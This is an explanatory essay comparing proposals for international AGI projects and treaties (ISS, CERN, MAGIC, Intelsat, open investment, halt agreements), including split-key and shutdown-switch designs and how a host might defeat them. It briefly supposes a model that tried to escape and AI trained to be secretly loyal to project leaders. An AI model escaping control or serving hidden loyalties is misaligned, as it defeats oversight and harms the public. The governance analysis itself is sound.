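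NASA plans to bring the International Space Station down at the end of 2030 or in early 2031. GAO (2026), the American government's audit office, reports that NASA spends about $3 billion a year on the station and will decide in 2027 whether to go ahead with the plan or keep the station in orbit longer. Russian engines would help lower its orbit from 2028, and a vehicle built by SpaceX would then push it into a remote part of the ocean.

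The partners need each other even to bring the station down. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) warned that Russia had not committed to the deorbit plan, which left it unclear whether the descent could be controlled. In mid-2026, NASA and the Russian space agency were still working out how much help the Russian side would provide.

### What would count as a module?

Data centers would make the best modules for an AI project, because each government could build and own one on its own soil, under its own laws, and link it to the others by cable. Canada earned its share of the space station by supplying a robotic arm, and a country without a large data center could likewise earn a share in another way, perhaps by supplying electricity, chipmaking equipment or a team that tests models.

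The finished model is harder to divide. If the partners took the station apart, the Japanese laboratory would still belong to Japan. Training an AI model turns everyone's computing power, data and ideas into a single set of weights, and nobody could say afterwards which of the numbers were Japanese. The partners would have to decide who holds the weights, and the station's rules are little help with that. There are three basic options:

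| Arrangement | Who could leave with a working model? | Who could shut the model down? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every partner has a full copy | Any partner | Nobody acting alone |
| One partner hosts the only copy | The host | The host |
| Each partner holds a different part | Nobody, without the other parts | Any partner |

Giving every partner a copy of the model is the simplest arrangement, but the partners then have no joint control over how each one uses it. If one partner hosts the model instead, the others have to trust it not to seize the weights, much as members of the Baruch Plan's authority would have had to trust countries with nuclear plants on their territory.

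The third arrangement is most like the station, because no partner could run the model alone. A large model already runs on many chips at once, with different layers on different chips. In principle, half of the layers could be in the United States and half in China, but this would slow the model down. Washington and Beijing are about 11,000 km apart and light in a cable travels about 200,000 km a second, so a round trip takes at least 0.11 seconds. A language model usually writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each has to pass through all the layers. The model could work on many answers at once, but it could write each one no faster than about nine words a second. Training the model this way would be slower still, because the two halves would have to exchange far more data.

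Splitting the weights would also bind the partners less tightly than the station does. A partner that could ask the shared model enough questions could train its own model on the answers. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had done this with OpenAI's models. The copy would probably be worse than the original, but the partner would own it outright.

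Members of the project could also depend on one another for chips, since no country makes the most advanced AI chips entirely by itself. A government that left could lose access to new chips, but the ones it already had would go on working for years. Dependence on the space station is more immediate, because the crew would be in trouble within days if the United States stopped supplying electricity.

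### Shares, decisions and delays

Allies could divide the compute fairly easily. Under a formula like the space station's, each partner would get a share based on what it contributed and could barter or sell any computing time it didn't need. The United States would probably get most of the total, as it did on the station.

It would be much harder to persuade China to accept that formula. If the United States contributed 50 units of compute and China 10, the United States would get 83 percent, and China's contribution would have helped its rival stay ahead. Russia avoided such a ranking by keeping its own segment of the station. The equivalent for AI would be two national laboratories that own their models and exchange a few services, such as safety tests or warnings about accidents. This would be easier to agree on than a single project, but each side would still be racing to build the better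 model.

The rules for decisions would also need to change. One aim in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* is that no single country ends up controlling superintelligence, which would be harder to achieve if a chair from one country had the last word. The station's rule protects the other partners by letting each refuse to carry out a decision on its own modules, but that protection could be dangerous for AI. If most partners voted to stop training a model that had tried to escape, a partner that refused could continue training it. A safer rule would require every partner to approve each major step and allow any partner to call a halt. This would slow the project, and a partner might threaten a halt to win concessions on something else.

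The partners' waiver of claims against each other would also be harder to justify for an AGI project. Most accidents on the station would harm the partners' equipment and crews, and both the partners and the crews accepted that risk. Countries outside the partnership can claim compensation under a 1972 treaty if a piece of the station falls on their territory. No such treaty exists for AI, which could harm people anywhere. Partners who could not sue each other would also have one less reason to be careful.

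Funding problems caused long delays on the station. Its partners promise only to make their best efforts to obtain funds, so a parliament can cut the money. Under the 1998 schedule, Europe's laboratory was due in orbit by October 2002, but it arrived in February 2008. NASA canceled its habitation module. A five-year delay would be fatal for an AI project that had to keep up with private companies. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative estimates that its laboratory would need at least $15 billion initially, and that this amount would multiply by 5 to 10 each year unless AI becomes much more efficient. Even at the lower rate, the cost would reach almost $1.9 trillion in the fourth year.

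### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

In April 2025, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposed that the two governments jointly back the best AI laboratory in the world. Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Salib teaches law at the University of Houston. Their proposal is the closest worked-out one for rivals, though it does not use the space station as its model.

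The proposal for a joint project starts from the view that a race to build AGI is dangerous. If the winner gains unassailable military dominance, the loser could be annihilated in a war. A country that sees itself falling behind therefore has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes. Racing also tempts both sides to neglect safety.

Goldstein and Salib think disarmament, the traditional answer, will not work for AI. Countries that build fewer missiles can spend the savings on schools and hospitals, but countries that give up advanced AI also give up new medicines and a great deal of wealth. Goldstein and Salib rely instead on the fact that one country's use of a model takes nothing away from another's. If the leader gave its rival a copy of every new model, the rival would catch up at once, and racing to build the best model would no longer bring a decisive advantage.

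A promise to share would not be credible on its own, because a government could keep its best model secret and hand over a worse one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want both countries to get their models from the same place. Their laboratory would have four main features:

1. **A merger.** The laboratory would combine the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of a leading company from each country. Their example is OpenAI and DeepSeek, which would become "OpenSeek".
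2. **Enormous resources.** Both governments would put their AI investments into it, so that it could offer the highest pay and quickly build up the world's largest stock of compute.
3. **One base model with two versions.** The laboratory would adapt the same model separately to each country's politics and values.
4. **Roughly equal compute for running the model.** A country with 10,000 times less compute than its rival could run 10,000 times fewer copies, so access to the same model would do it little good.

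The fourth feature is the most important and probably the hardest to get. In the earlier example, where the United States had 50 units of compute and China had 10, an equal division would give each 30. The United States would have to give 40 percent of its compute to its main rival, after years of restricting China's access to advanced chips. The two governments would also have to keep checking the balance, since either could buy or build more chips. Goldstein and Salib do not explain how the governments would do that.

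Equal access to a model does not guarantee equal power. One country might have more robots, better factories or an army that adopted AI more quickly. It might also secretly improve its copy of the model. But these gaps would probably be smaller and grow more slowly than the gap between a country with superintelligence and one without it. A government that was only slightly behind would have less reason to start a war.

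Goldstein and Salib also expect the laboratory to be more careful than two racing companies, since neither government would fear that the other was pulling ahead. That is plausible, but a joint laboratory could also make AI more dangerous sooner. Researchers who now keep secrets from one another would share what they know, which Goldstein and Salib welcome because it speeds up progress. Both countries would also be exposed to any hidden flaw in the shared base model.

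### Where the comparison breaks down

The International Space Station never offered any partner military dominance. The United States and Russia cooperated on a civilian laboratory and kept their missiles and spy satellites separate. The partner that provides a module judges for itself whether a proposed use is peaceful, which is tolerable because the scientific equipment on board is unlikely to decide a war. A powerful AI model could both design vaccines and plan cyberattacks, so partners in an AGI project would not be able to share its harmless capabilities while keeping the dangerous ones under national control.

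Another difference is that private companies already build the leading AI models and earn large revenues from them. In 1998, no company was about to launch a rival space station, and governments were the only customers that mattered. Merging OpenAI with DeepSeek would leave out competitors such as Google and Anthropic, and one of them might well be ahead. The governments could try to buy all the leading companies or force them to join, which the station's founders never had to do.

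The 1993 bargain also depended on unusual circumstances. Russia badly needed money, and a few hundred million dollars made a real difference. China can pay for its own AI research, so American leaders would have to offer something it could not get alone, such as advanced chips or assurance that the United States would not race ahead, and both are much harder to give than cash.

The comparison is more useful on how governments that distrust each other can cooperate. The station shows that they can honor a detailed agreement for decades, as long as breaking it would hurt them immediately, and that they can work together without revealing everything. Engineers need to know exactly how two modules connect, but not how each one works inside. Two AI laboratories could likewise agree on a common test for dangerous abilities and run it on their own models without exchanging weights or training methods,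 though each would want some proof that the other had run it.

### Would it stop secret national projects?

The International Space Station's partners never had to worry about one of them secretly running a rival project. The treaty leaves them free to run their own space programs, and Russia kept its older station, Mir, in orbit until 2001. A secret station would be hard to hide from amateur astronomers and would not threaten anyone much. A secret AI project might threaten others, and it might also escape detection, since large data centers are visible but the work inside them is not.

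Goldstein and Salib answer that a secret project would be futile. The joint laboratory would have the best researchers and the most compute. As long as it stayed at the frontier, each government would know it already had access to the best AI in the world.

A government running a secret project would already have a copy of the joint laboratory's current model, along with whatever its researchers had learned there, and would only have to improve on them. Suppose the laboratory has 160 units of compute and the government has secretly kept back 20. If the compute needed to train a model of a given quality halves every year, the secret project would need three years to match the laboratory's current model without this head start. If the compute needed falls to a sixth of its previous level each year, it would need 14 months. The secret project would also benefit from everything the laboratory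 went on to discover, without sharing its own discoveries.

This matters less if every improvement takes an enormous amount of compute, because 20 units will then achieve little and Goldstein and Salib are probably right. But if a clever idea can make up for a shortage of chips, a small secret team could take the lead. Neither government could be sure which was true, so each would have some reason to run a secret project as insurance and to assume that the other was doing the same.

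Stricter secrecy would help only a little. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative calls for member countries to pass laws against leaking knowledge from the laboratory, and for staff to be vetted and supervised more rigorously than at the most dangerous nuclear and biological laboratories. These measures might stop an employee from selling secrets, but they would not stop a government that wanted its own citizens to bring the knowledge home.

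Outcompeting secret projects also conflicts with being careful. The joint laboratory might need to stop for six months to fix a serious safety problem. But a secret project could catch up or overtake it in that time, and the two governments would lose the assurance that made the arrangement work. The laboratory could safely pause only if both governments were confident that nobody else was still training.

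Other proposals therefore combine a joint project with a ban on competitors. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would make their project the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a joint project one possible way to end a treaty that restricts AI, and assumes that everyone outside the project would remain under the restrictions. It warns that this would take "a perhaps unprecedented level of international coordination", and that a successful project could become powerful relative to any single member. If the treaty could end only after a particular country joined the project, that country could keep everyone else under the restrictions by staying out.

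An enforceable ban would answer the objection about secret projects. Inspectors would have to check data centers in both countries, including military ones, well enough to notice if 20 of 180 units of compute were missing. The station's partners never agreed to such inspections. If the United States and China did, they could also use them to limit what each country trained in its own laboratories, and might decide that they did not need to merge the laboratories.

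## Other designs for a shared AGI project: CERN, MAGIC, Intelsat and open investment

Two precedents come up repeatedly in the more detailed plans for a shared AGI project: CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Intelsat, which built the first worldwide communications satellite network. The five main designs differ most in how they would treat AGI work outside the project.

| Design | Who may join | Who controls it | Ban on frontier AI elsewhere? | Who benefits |
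| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CERN-like laboratory | Middle powers, such as EU countries, Britain and Canada | Member governments together | No | Members |
| MAGIC | Every country | Signatories, under rules still to be written | Yes | All signatories |
| Allied partnership | The United States, its allies and leading companies | The United States, after consulting the others | No, but the project could get the best chips first | The United States most, then its partners |
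| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then anyone who buys in | The United States, with an allied say on major decisions | Yes, above a compute limit | Investors, and countries that respect the limit |
| Open investment | Anyone who can buy shares | Shareholders, under the host country's laws | Optional | Shareholders, and governments through taxes |

### A laboratory for the middle powers

European countries pooled their money in CERN because particle accelerators had become too expensive for a university, and then for a small country. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) think frontier AI has reached the same point. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, they propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI that cannot keep up on their own with the United States or China. Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, is a co-author.

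They argue that such a country now has two bad options. If it relies on American or Chinese models, the supplier can copy its data, hold back the best versions or cut off service. If it avoids them, its economy and army fall behind. Free open-weight models help for now, but governments may stop companies from releasing them once they become dangerous enough.

In October 2025, the United States had computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries had 79,000 between them. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. That would be over six times the six countries' total but less than half of what the United States already had, though newer chips would count for more. Abecassis and colleagues also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other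 than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who left for American companies and would have to be persuaded to return.

Whether the middle powers can afford to train frontier models depends on which forecast of training costs is right. Abecassis and colleagues expect the largest training run to cost $6.6 billion in 2028, and at the same rate of growth it would cost about $37 billion in 2030. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* recommends a budget of €30 to 35 billion over three years, which might be enough to stay close to the frontier. But Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which would be far more than the middle powers could afford.

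The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a project that member governments would control. The first members would be the EU and its close economic partners, along with countries such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Two boards of independent experts would advise them, and tiers of membership would protect sensitive technology.

This design does more for its members' independence than for the world's safety. It bans nothing, so at best it would add a careful competitor to a race that already has several careless ones. The threat of pursuing it might still be useful. Belfield, whose plan for an AI agency modeled on the IAEA also includes an American-led project, argues that allies who could build their own AI would be better placed to demand a say in an American one.

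### MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban everywhere else

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would enforce its monopoly on advanced AI by limiting the compute that anyone else could use for training, and would lower the limit as training methods improved. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that member governments order cloud companies to block training runs above the limit. They think this would need no new monitoring within a country, because cloud companies already record how much compute their customers use. These records would not reveal a company or an army training a model in its own data center. Hausenloy and colleagues also propose keeping a directory of advanced chips and withholding those chips from countries outside the agreement, and these measures are essential to closing that gap.

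The laboratory's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, which was at the frontier in 2023, and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. They would move on to stronger models only if they succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Nobody can yet prove that a large general-purpose model is safe, so the wait might be long. GPT-4 is also now far behind products that people use every day, which would make it much harder to win support for the ban than it was in 2023.

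Security would resemble a nuclear weapons program's. The computers would have no connection to the internet, and staff would accept checks on their private lives and could be imprisoned for leaking secrets. Any country could join the ban and share the benefits, but only selected researchers would be admitted. The first benefits would probably be scientific discoveries, such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to share with every member.

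Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a single secretive laboratory might have fewer good ideas than many competing ones, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They imagine the United States and a few other countries starting with national bans, but do not address the hardest part of the plan, which is getting governments to accept the ban.

### An American project with allied partners

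Belfield considers CERN a poor guide because its physics has little military use, whereas frontier AI may be a vital strategic asset. He prefers the model of the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with Lockheed Martin and allies who paid part of the cost in return for limited access. The partners in his AI project would include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU countries, along with companies such as Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic.

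The allies would have no formal vote. Belfield considers unanimity, one vote per country and votes weighted by financial contribution, but thinks each risks gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects the United States to consult its partners and then decide. The allies' influence would come from threatening to leave and withdraw their contributions. This threat would be serious from the Netherlands or Taiwan, whose companies make machines and chips that the project could not easily replace.

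Under Belfield's proposal, private companies could still legally train frontier models, but after a successful pilot, chipmakers would sell each new generation of chips to the project first, and perhaps only to the project. If the project got all of the newest chips, this would work much like a ban. Members could use the project's models over the internet, or a licensed body in each country could hold a copy under supervision, much as power stations hold enriched uranium under IAEA safeguards.

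Belfield compares his project with a private one and a purely national one on seven qualities. He ranks it first on five of them, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The F-35 program also became notorious for delays and rising costs, which would be a bigger problem in a race.

### How Intelsat began, and how the United States lost control of it

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man into space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. One answer was a worldwide satellite network, which he proposed publicly in May. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the likely alternative was a monopoly by AT&T, the telephone company, which had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. American leaders wanted to reach those countries before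 they became communist.

Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to work with other countries on the network. The United States then negotiated only with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. It avoided the UN because it feared Soviet delays there and expected poorer countries to insist on one vote each. In August 1964, the governments signed a temporary agreement that created Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager.

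Votes in Intelsat depended on how much each country was likely to use the system. The United States began with 60.1 percent and had a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent, so nothing could pass without it. But on 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5 percent from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so some European countries had to agree. On a few urgent matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, so Europe could only delay these decisions. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

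Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The temporary agreement required a new round of talks, which the other members had demanded in return for accepting American control. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent, and COMSAT gave up management by 1979. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and undersea cables, and became a private company in 2001.

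The United States accepted this bargain partly because everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. It had control while the most important choices were still open, and gave it up later. With AGI, the lead might grow instead. Forethought's plan for an AGI project similarly requires members to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But if the project had built superintelligence by then and the United States controlled it, the other members would have much less bargaining power than Europe had in 1969.

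### Intelsat for AGI, and who could outvote whom

Forethought proposes nine founding countries. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the supply of chips. Taiwan is too, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

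The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members would agree not to train a model with more than 10^27 operations unless the project approved it and checked that the model would not learn to automate AI research. Non-members that respected the same limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing" and would get a share of the profits, paid access to some models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would end all AI-related trade with non-members that did not meet these conditions.

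The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and therefore of the votes. The eight other founders would share 15 percent, countries in good standing would get 10 percent, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale.

An ordinary decision needs more than half the votes. The United States has 52 percent, so it could pass one alone and block any proposal. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). They include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting whom the AI may be loyal to, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty.

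On a major decision, the United States would be 14.7 points short. Suppose that the other eight founders hold equal shares of about 1.9 percent, that countries buy everything on sale and that all of this equity carries votes:

| Who votes in favor | Votes | Founders | Does a major decision pass? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The United States alone | 52% | 1 | No |
| The United States and seven other founders | 65.1% | 8 | No |
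| All nine founders | 67% | 9 | Yes, barely |
| The United States, five other founders and all countries in good standing | 71.4% | 6 | Yes |
| The United States and all the buyers | 75% | 1 | No |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | No |

To pass a major decision, the United States would therefore need the support of at least five other founders, plus some votes from outside the founding group unless all eight other founders agreed. Any four founders could block a major decision, even if they held only 7.5 percent of the votes between them.

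However, the draft treaty in the appendix to Forethought's proposal omits the rule about founders and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The United States could then get the 14.7 percentage points it lacks from countries that had bought shares, without the support of any other founder.

The shares for sale create another problem, because companies and individuals may own equity but not vote. Forethought does not specify whether a two-thirds majority means two-thirds of all equity or of the votes that countries can cast. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and those shares were not counted, the American 52 percent would be 67.5 percent of the remaining 77, enough under the draft treaty for the United States to amend it alone. The United States could also do this at the beginning, before anyone had bought the shares on sale. The rule about founders is therefore the allies' main protection,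 and they would be foolish to sign a treaty without it.

The list of major decisions also omits starting or pausing a training run. The policy for scaling up safely, which members would have to agree on by a two-thirds vote, might cover this. If it did not, the United States could begin training a dangerous model on its own authority, and the allies would have a say only when it wanted to deploy the model.

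### Shutdown switches and split keys

Half of the project's data centers would be in the United States, so the other founders would worry that it might seize everything once AGI existed. Forethought proposes two safeguards. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, and six of the nine would have to consent before anyone could decrypt them. Leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that shut the data centers down.

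A method called secret sharing can enforce a rule like six out of nine. In its simplest form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder knows one other point on the line. Countless lines pass through a single point, so one holder learns nothing about the key, but any two holders can draw the line and read off the key. For six holders out of nine, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

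Splitting the key protects a model in storage much better than one in use. Computing directly on encrypted weights is far too slow for a large model, so the chips need a readable copy. Once six founders had unlocked the model, that copy would be in data centers that the host government could enter. Special chips can make the weights hard to extract, but a government with good engineers and physical possession of the chips would have a fair chance of extracting them.

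Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a more robust switch. Each of several countries holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message, and the data centers run only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could stop the machines by withholding their messages, but five could not. The host could disable a switch that waits for an order to stop by cutting the cable. That would not work with this design, but the host could try to replace the parts that check for messages.

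Neither device would restrain a determined host for long, but both could make a seizure slower and more obvious, giving the allies time to stop supplying chips and take over the data centers on their own soil. Hackers would try to get control of the switches. If any one founder could stop the whole project, New Zealand could threaten to do so to win concessions, while requiring several founders to agree might be too slow in an emergency. The United States might refuse the switches altogether. A milder version would give each founder a share of the chips and the power to destroy only that share.

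### Shares for anyone who can pay

Bostrom's own proposal is for ordinary companies to build AGI and for investors all over the world, including governments, pension funds and individuals in rival countries, to buy shares in them. This would need no new treaty. He thinks the world is already fairly close to this, because anyone with access to the stock market can buy shares in companies such as Alphabet and Meta, though a few people control both.

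The host government, probably the American one, would regulate the companies and could block an unsafe model. It would also promise not to nationalize them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom does not expect promises alone to be enough. Influential people at home and abroad would own shares, which would give them a personal reason to resist a seizure, and the companies could keep some data centers and model weights overseas.

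In one version of the proposal, several companies compete, as they do now. In the other, governments favor a single company with subsidies and restrictions on its rivals, so that it can slow down without losing its lead when its AI becomes dangerous. Bostrom does not choose between them. The choice matters a great deal for existential risk, because the first version spreads ownership of the companies but leaves them racing each other.

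He argues that open investment would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude about 96 percent of humanity. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). World share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while a project that all Americans owned equally and nobody else owned would score 0.96. Open investment is more equal by this measure, but both are very unequal.

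A much smaller group could also control the company than owns it. Bostrom suggests several classes of share, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, though he stresses that these numbers are only illustrative. In this example, 1,000 shares of the top class would carry as many votes as a million ordinary shares, but earn only a thousandth as much profit. He would reserve the classes with more votes for citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI, which would reward cooperation. Chinese investors might then own a large part of the company but have almost no say in it.

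Open investment would be quicker to set up than Intelsat for AGI, and private investors would cover most of the cost. Foreign governments might still prefer the Intelsat design, since taxes on an American company's profits go mainly to the United States. Bostrom intends open investment only for the period before full superintelligence. He expects the world to need a different system of government after that.

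### Too much power in one place

The most serious objection to any single project is the power it would have. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concluded, very tentatively, that merging the West's projects would probably do more harm than good. Competing companies have the skill and the motive to expose one another's misconduct, and they have to sell their best models to survive, which spreads the benefits. A single project would not face this scrutiny or need to sell its best models, so its leaders could keep the strongest AI for themselves. They might also find it easier to train the AI to be secretly loyal to them.

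Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how such a project could end up ruling the world without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide whose instructions the AI follows. If the AI then improved itself very quickly, the project might be able to disarm every army and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Other governments would keep only the power the board chose to leave them. If the AI improved more slowly, rivals would have time to catch up. Nobody knows how fast it would improve.

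Forethought treats this danger as a reason to share control. It argues that if one project is going to become that powerful, several democratic governments would be safer owners than one government or one chief executive, because the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. It also favors temporary terms, so that people can design something better later with AI's help. It wants voting shares to be fixed because, if votes followed population, a country could seize control by creating millions of digital citizens.

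This is a good argument against a project run by one country. It is a weaker argument against leaving development to several well-regulated companies, since nobody can be sure that a project with overwhelming power would keep obeying its own rules. The Intelsat design is the most vulnerable to this risk, because the member with the most votes would also host half the machines. Forethought now tentatively favors a shared project over the other realistic options, but it does not plan to continue the work.

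### Slow decisions and more people to leak

International bodies are often slow. Bostrom doubts that a CERN-like project could keep up with private companies, and the Intelsat countries took two years to agree on even a temporary arrangement. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that the allies need influence over only a few decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day. That should make the project faster, but it gives up much of the shared control that was the reason for having partners.

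Slow decisions matter less if other projects are banned from training frontier models. Under such a ban, MAGIC could take ten years over a decision, whereas a CERN-like laboratory without one would fall behind other developers. A project also needs to be able to stop a training run more quickly than it can start one. It could require six founders to approve a new run but let any three pause one for a month, which would limit the harm from both haste and deadlock.

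A leak from any one member can expose a shared project's secrets, so every additional member makes a leak more likely. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging Soviet spy in the American atomic bomb project, was a British citizen.

Belfield replies that the United States already shares highly secret intelligence with its closest allies. He would put all the data centers in the United States and have American security agencies protect them. That would make theft harder, but it would also make it possible for the American government to take control of the whole project. The split keys offer a better compromise, since no single member could give away a stored model. They would not protect the ideas behind the model, which a researcher could remember and take home.

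Having one project instead of several might not improve security much either. There would be fewer systems to defend, but Forethought warns that rivals would try harder to break into the single project.

### China and everyone else

The nine founding countries in Intelsat for AGI have less than a tenth of the world's population. Forethought admits that this is unjust to everyone else, but thinks the United States would accept nothing broader. It also argues that including authoritarian governments could make the project more authoritarian. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their own country, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to take part. These views about domestic government are weak evidence of how a country's diplomats would vote on an international board.

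Excluded countries would get a small share of the equity in return for their restraint. Countries in good standing would receive 10 percent between them, half divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China, with about 17 percent of the world's people, would get roughly 0.9 percent of the equity, about half as much as the average small founder. It could buy more, but even all 23 percent on sale would not be enough to block a major decision.

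China seems to have little reason to give up its own frontier models for that. Bostrom concedes that rivals would probably continue their own projects under his model too, though owning shares might make them a little less desperate to win. Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of theft. But he thinks China would fear an allied project less than a purely American one, because many governments would have to keep a planned surprise attack secret, and the partners could show China some of their safety tests.

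MAGIC and the joint American and Chinese laboratory deal with this objection better because they would include China, but they would also require much more trust. A design without China can begin sooner, but it cannot end the race unless China accepts limits under a separate agreement.

### Should even a shared project build it?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that has worked on AI risk for over two decades, rejects the goal these designs share. Cooperation can remove the pressure to race, but it cannot supply knowledge that nobody has. Two of MIRI's leaders wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the book's website, compares an international AI laboratory to an international team of alchemists, who would be no better at turning lead into gold than one alchemist working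 alone.

MIRI also doubts that such a laboratory would stop when it should. The laboratory's directors would hear year after year that the next model was safe and might cure cancer, and they would have to keep refusing, possibly for decades. Another postponement would have been embarrassing for the Chernobyl operators, who went ahead with their fatal test after three earlier attempts had failed, and for NASA, which launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays in quick succession.

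The underlying worry is sound, although two disasters do not show that people always give in on the fourth attempt, and NASA has called off many launches without harm. A review board with a 99.9 percent chance of judging each dangerous proposal correctly would still have about an 86 percent chance of approving at least one out of 2,000. Separating the board from the researchers and requiring the researchers to prove that each step is safe would reduce the errors but could not eliminate them.

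The alchemy comparison holds only if researchers cannot learn to control superintelligence by working on weaker systems first. Hausenloy and colleagues are betting that they can if they aren't rushed. MIRI thinks humanity should eventually build smarter-than-human AI, but would rather invest first in making people more intelligent. Both groups want a worldwide ban on frontier training but disagree about whether one laboratory should be exempt.

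## A treaty to halt or slow AI, and how compliance would be checked

As an alternative to a shared laboratory, MIRI proposes a treaty that would stop everyone from training more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. Other proposals would only slow development down. Both kinds of agreement need verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others comply, because a government that holds back while its rival secretly continues could end up worse off than if it had never signed.

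### The draft treaty to halt AI

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They think that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If both countries halted but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore try to bring in nearly every country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and would use sanctions where those offers were not enough.

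An Executive Council would run the agreement, and at first the United States and China would be its only members. Two members could change the rules quickly, which is useful because AI is developing so fast. But if one of them cheated, it could presumably block any decision against itself, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can. The main deterrent would be that each country gathers its own intelligence and could resume training if it caught the other cheating.

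The draft sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, together | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Banned |
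| Running existing models, or building narrow ones such as self-driving software | Allowed, within the limits above |

The ban on training starts well below today's frontier. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using both, but nobody could train another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and it might be impossible to correct a limit that was too high. The chip limit is also low. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so many universities and small companies would have to accept monitoring.

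The ban on research is the most unusual part. A treaty that limited only compute would still let AI improve through better algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. To detect banned work, governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods on an agreed list, since a new method would suggest forbidden research. These checks might expose a secret program once it began to train models, but they would reveal little about researchers still working out ideas on paper.

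If a country openly broke the rules or refused to join, the coalition would start with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions. It could then disrupt the country's AI project in other ways, possibly including sabotage or military force. The treaty's restrictions on AI would last until certain conditions were met, such as a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

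Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and create tools that an authoritarian government could misuse. They reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might control superintelligence. This comparison is fair if superintelligence is close but weak if it is decades away, because the surveillance would begin immediately. They also concede that governments are not yet willing to sign, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

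### A one-month pause to negotiate

Forethought, which designed the Intelsat-style project, has proposed a convention that would require much less at first. It would set an AI capability threshold in advance. Once AI crossed it, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and start international talks on treaties to govern what came next.

The United States would lose fairly little by accepting this trigger. If its lead is about six months, a one-month pause would use up about a sixth of it. But a month is very little time to negotiate an agreement. Even Intelsat's temporary agreement took two years. The talks could succeed only if governments had drafted most of the text beforehand.

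Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for dangerous capabilities to appear before halting AI development. Once a model can do catastrophic harm simply by running, a treaty has to control the use of AI as well as its training, which is much more intrusive. Researchers also cannot reliably predict when such capabilities will appear.

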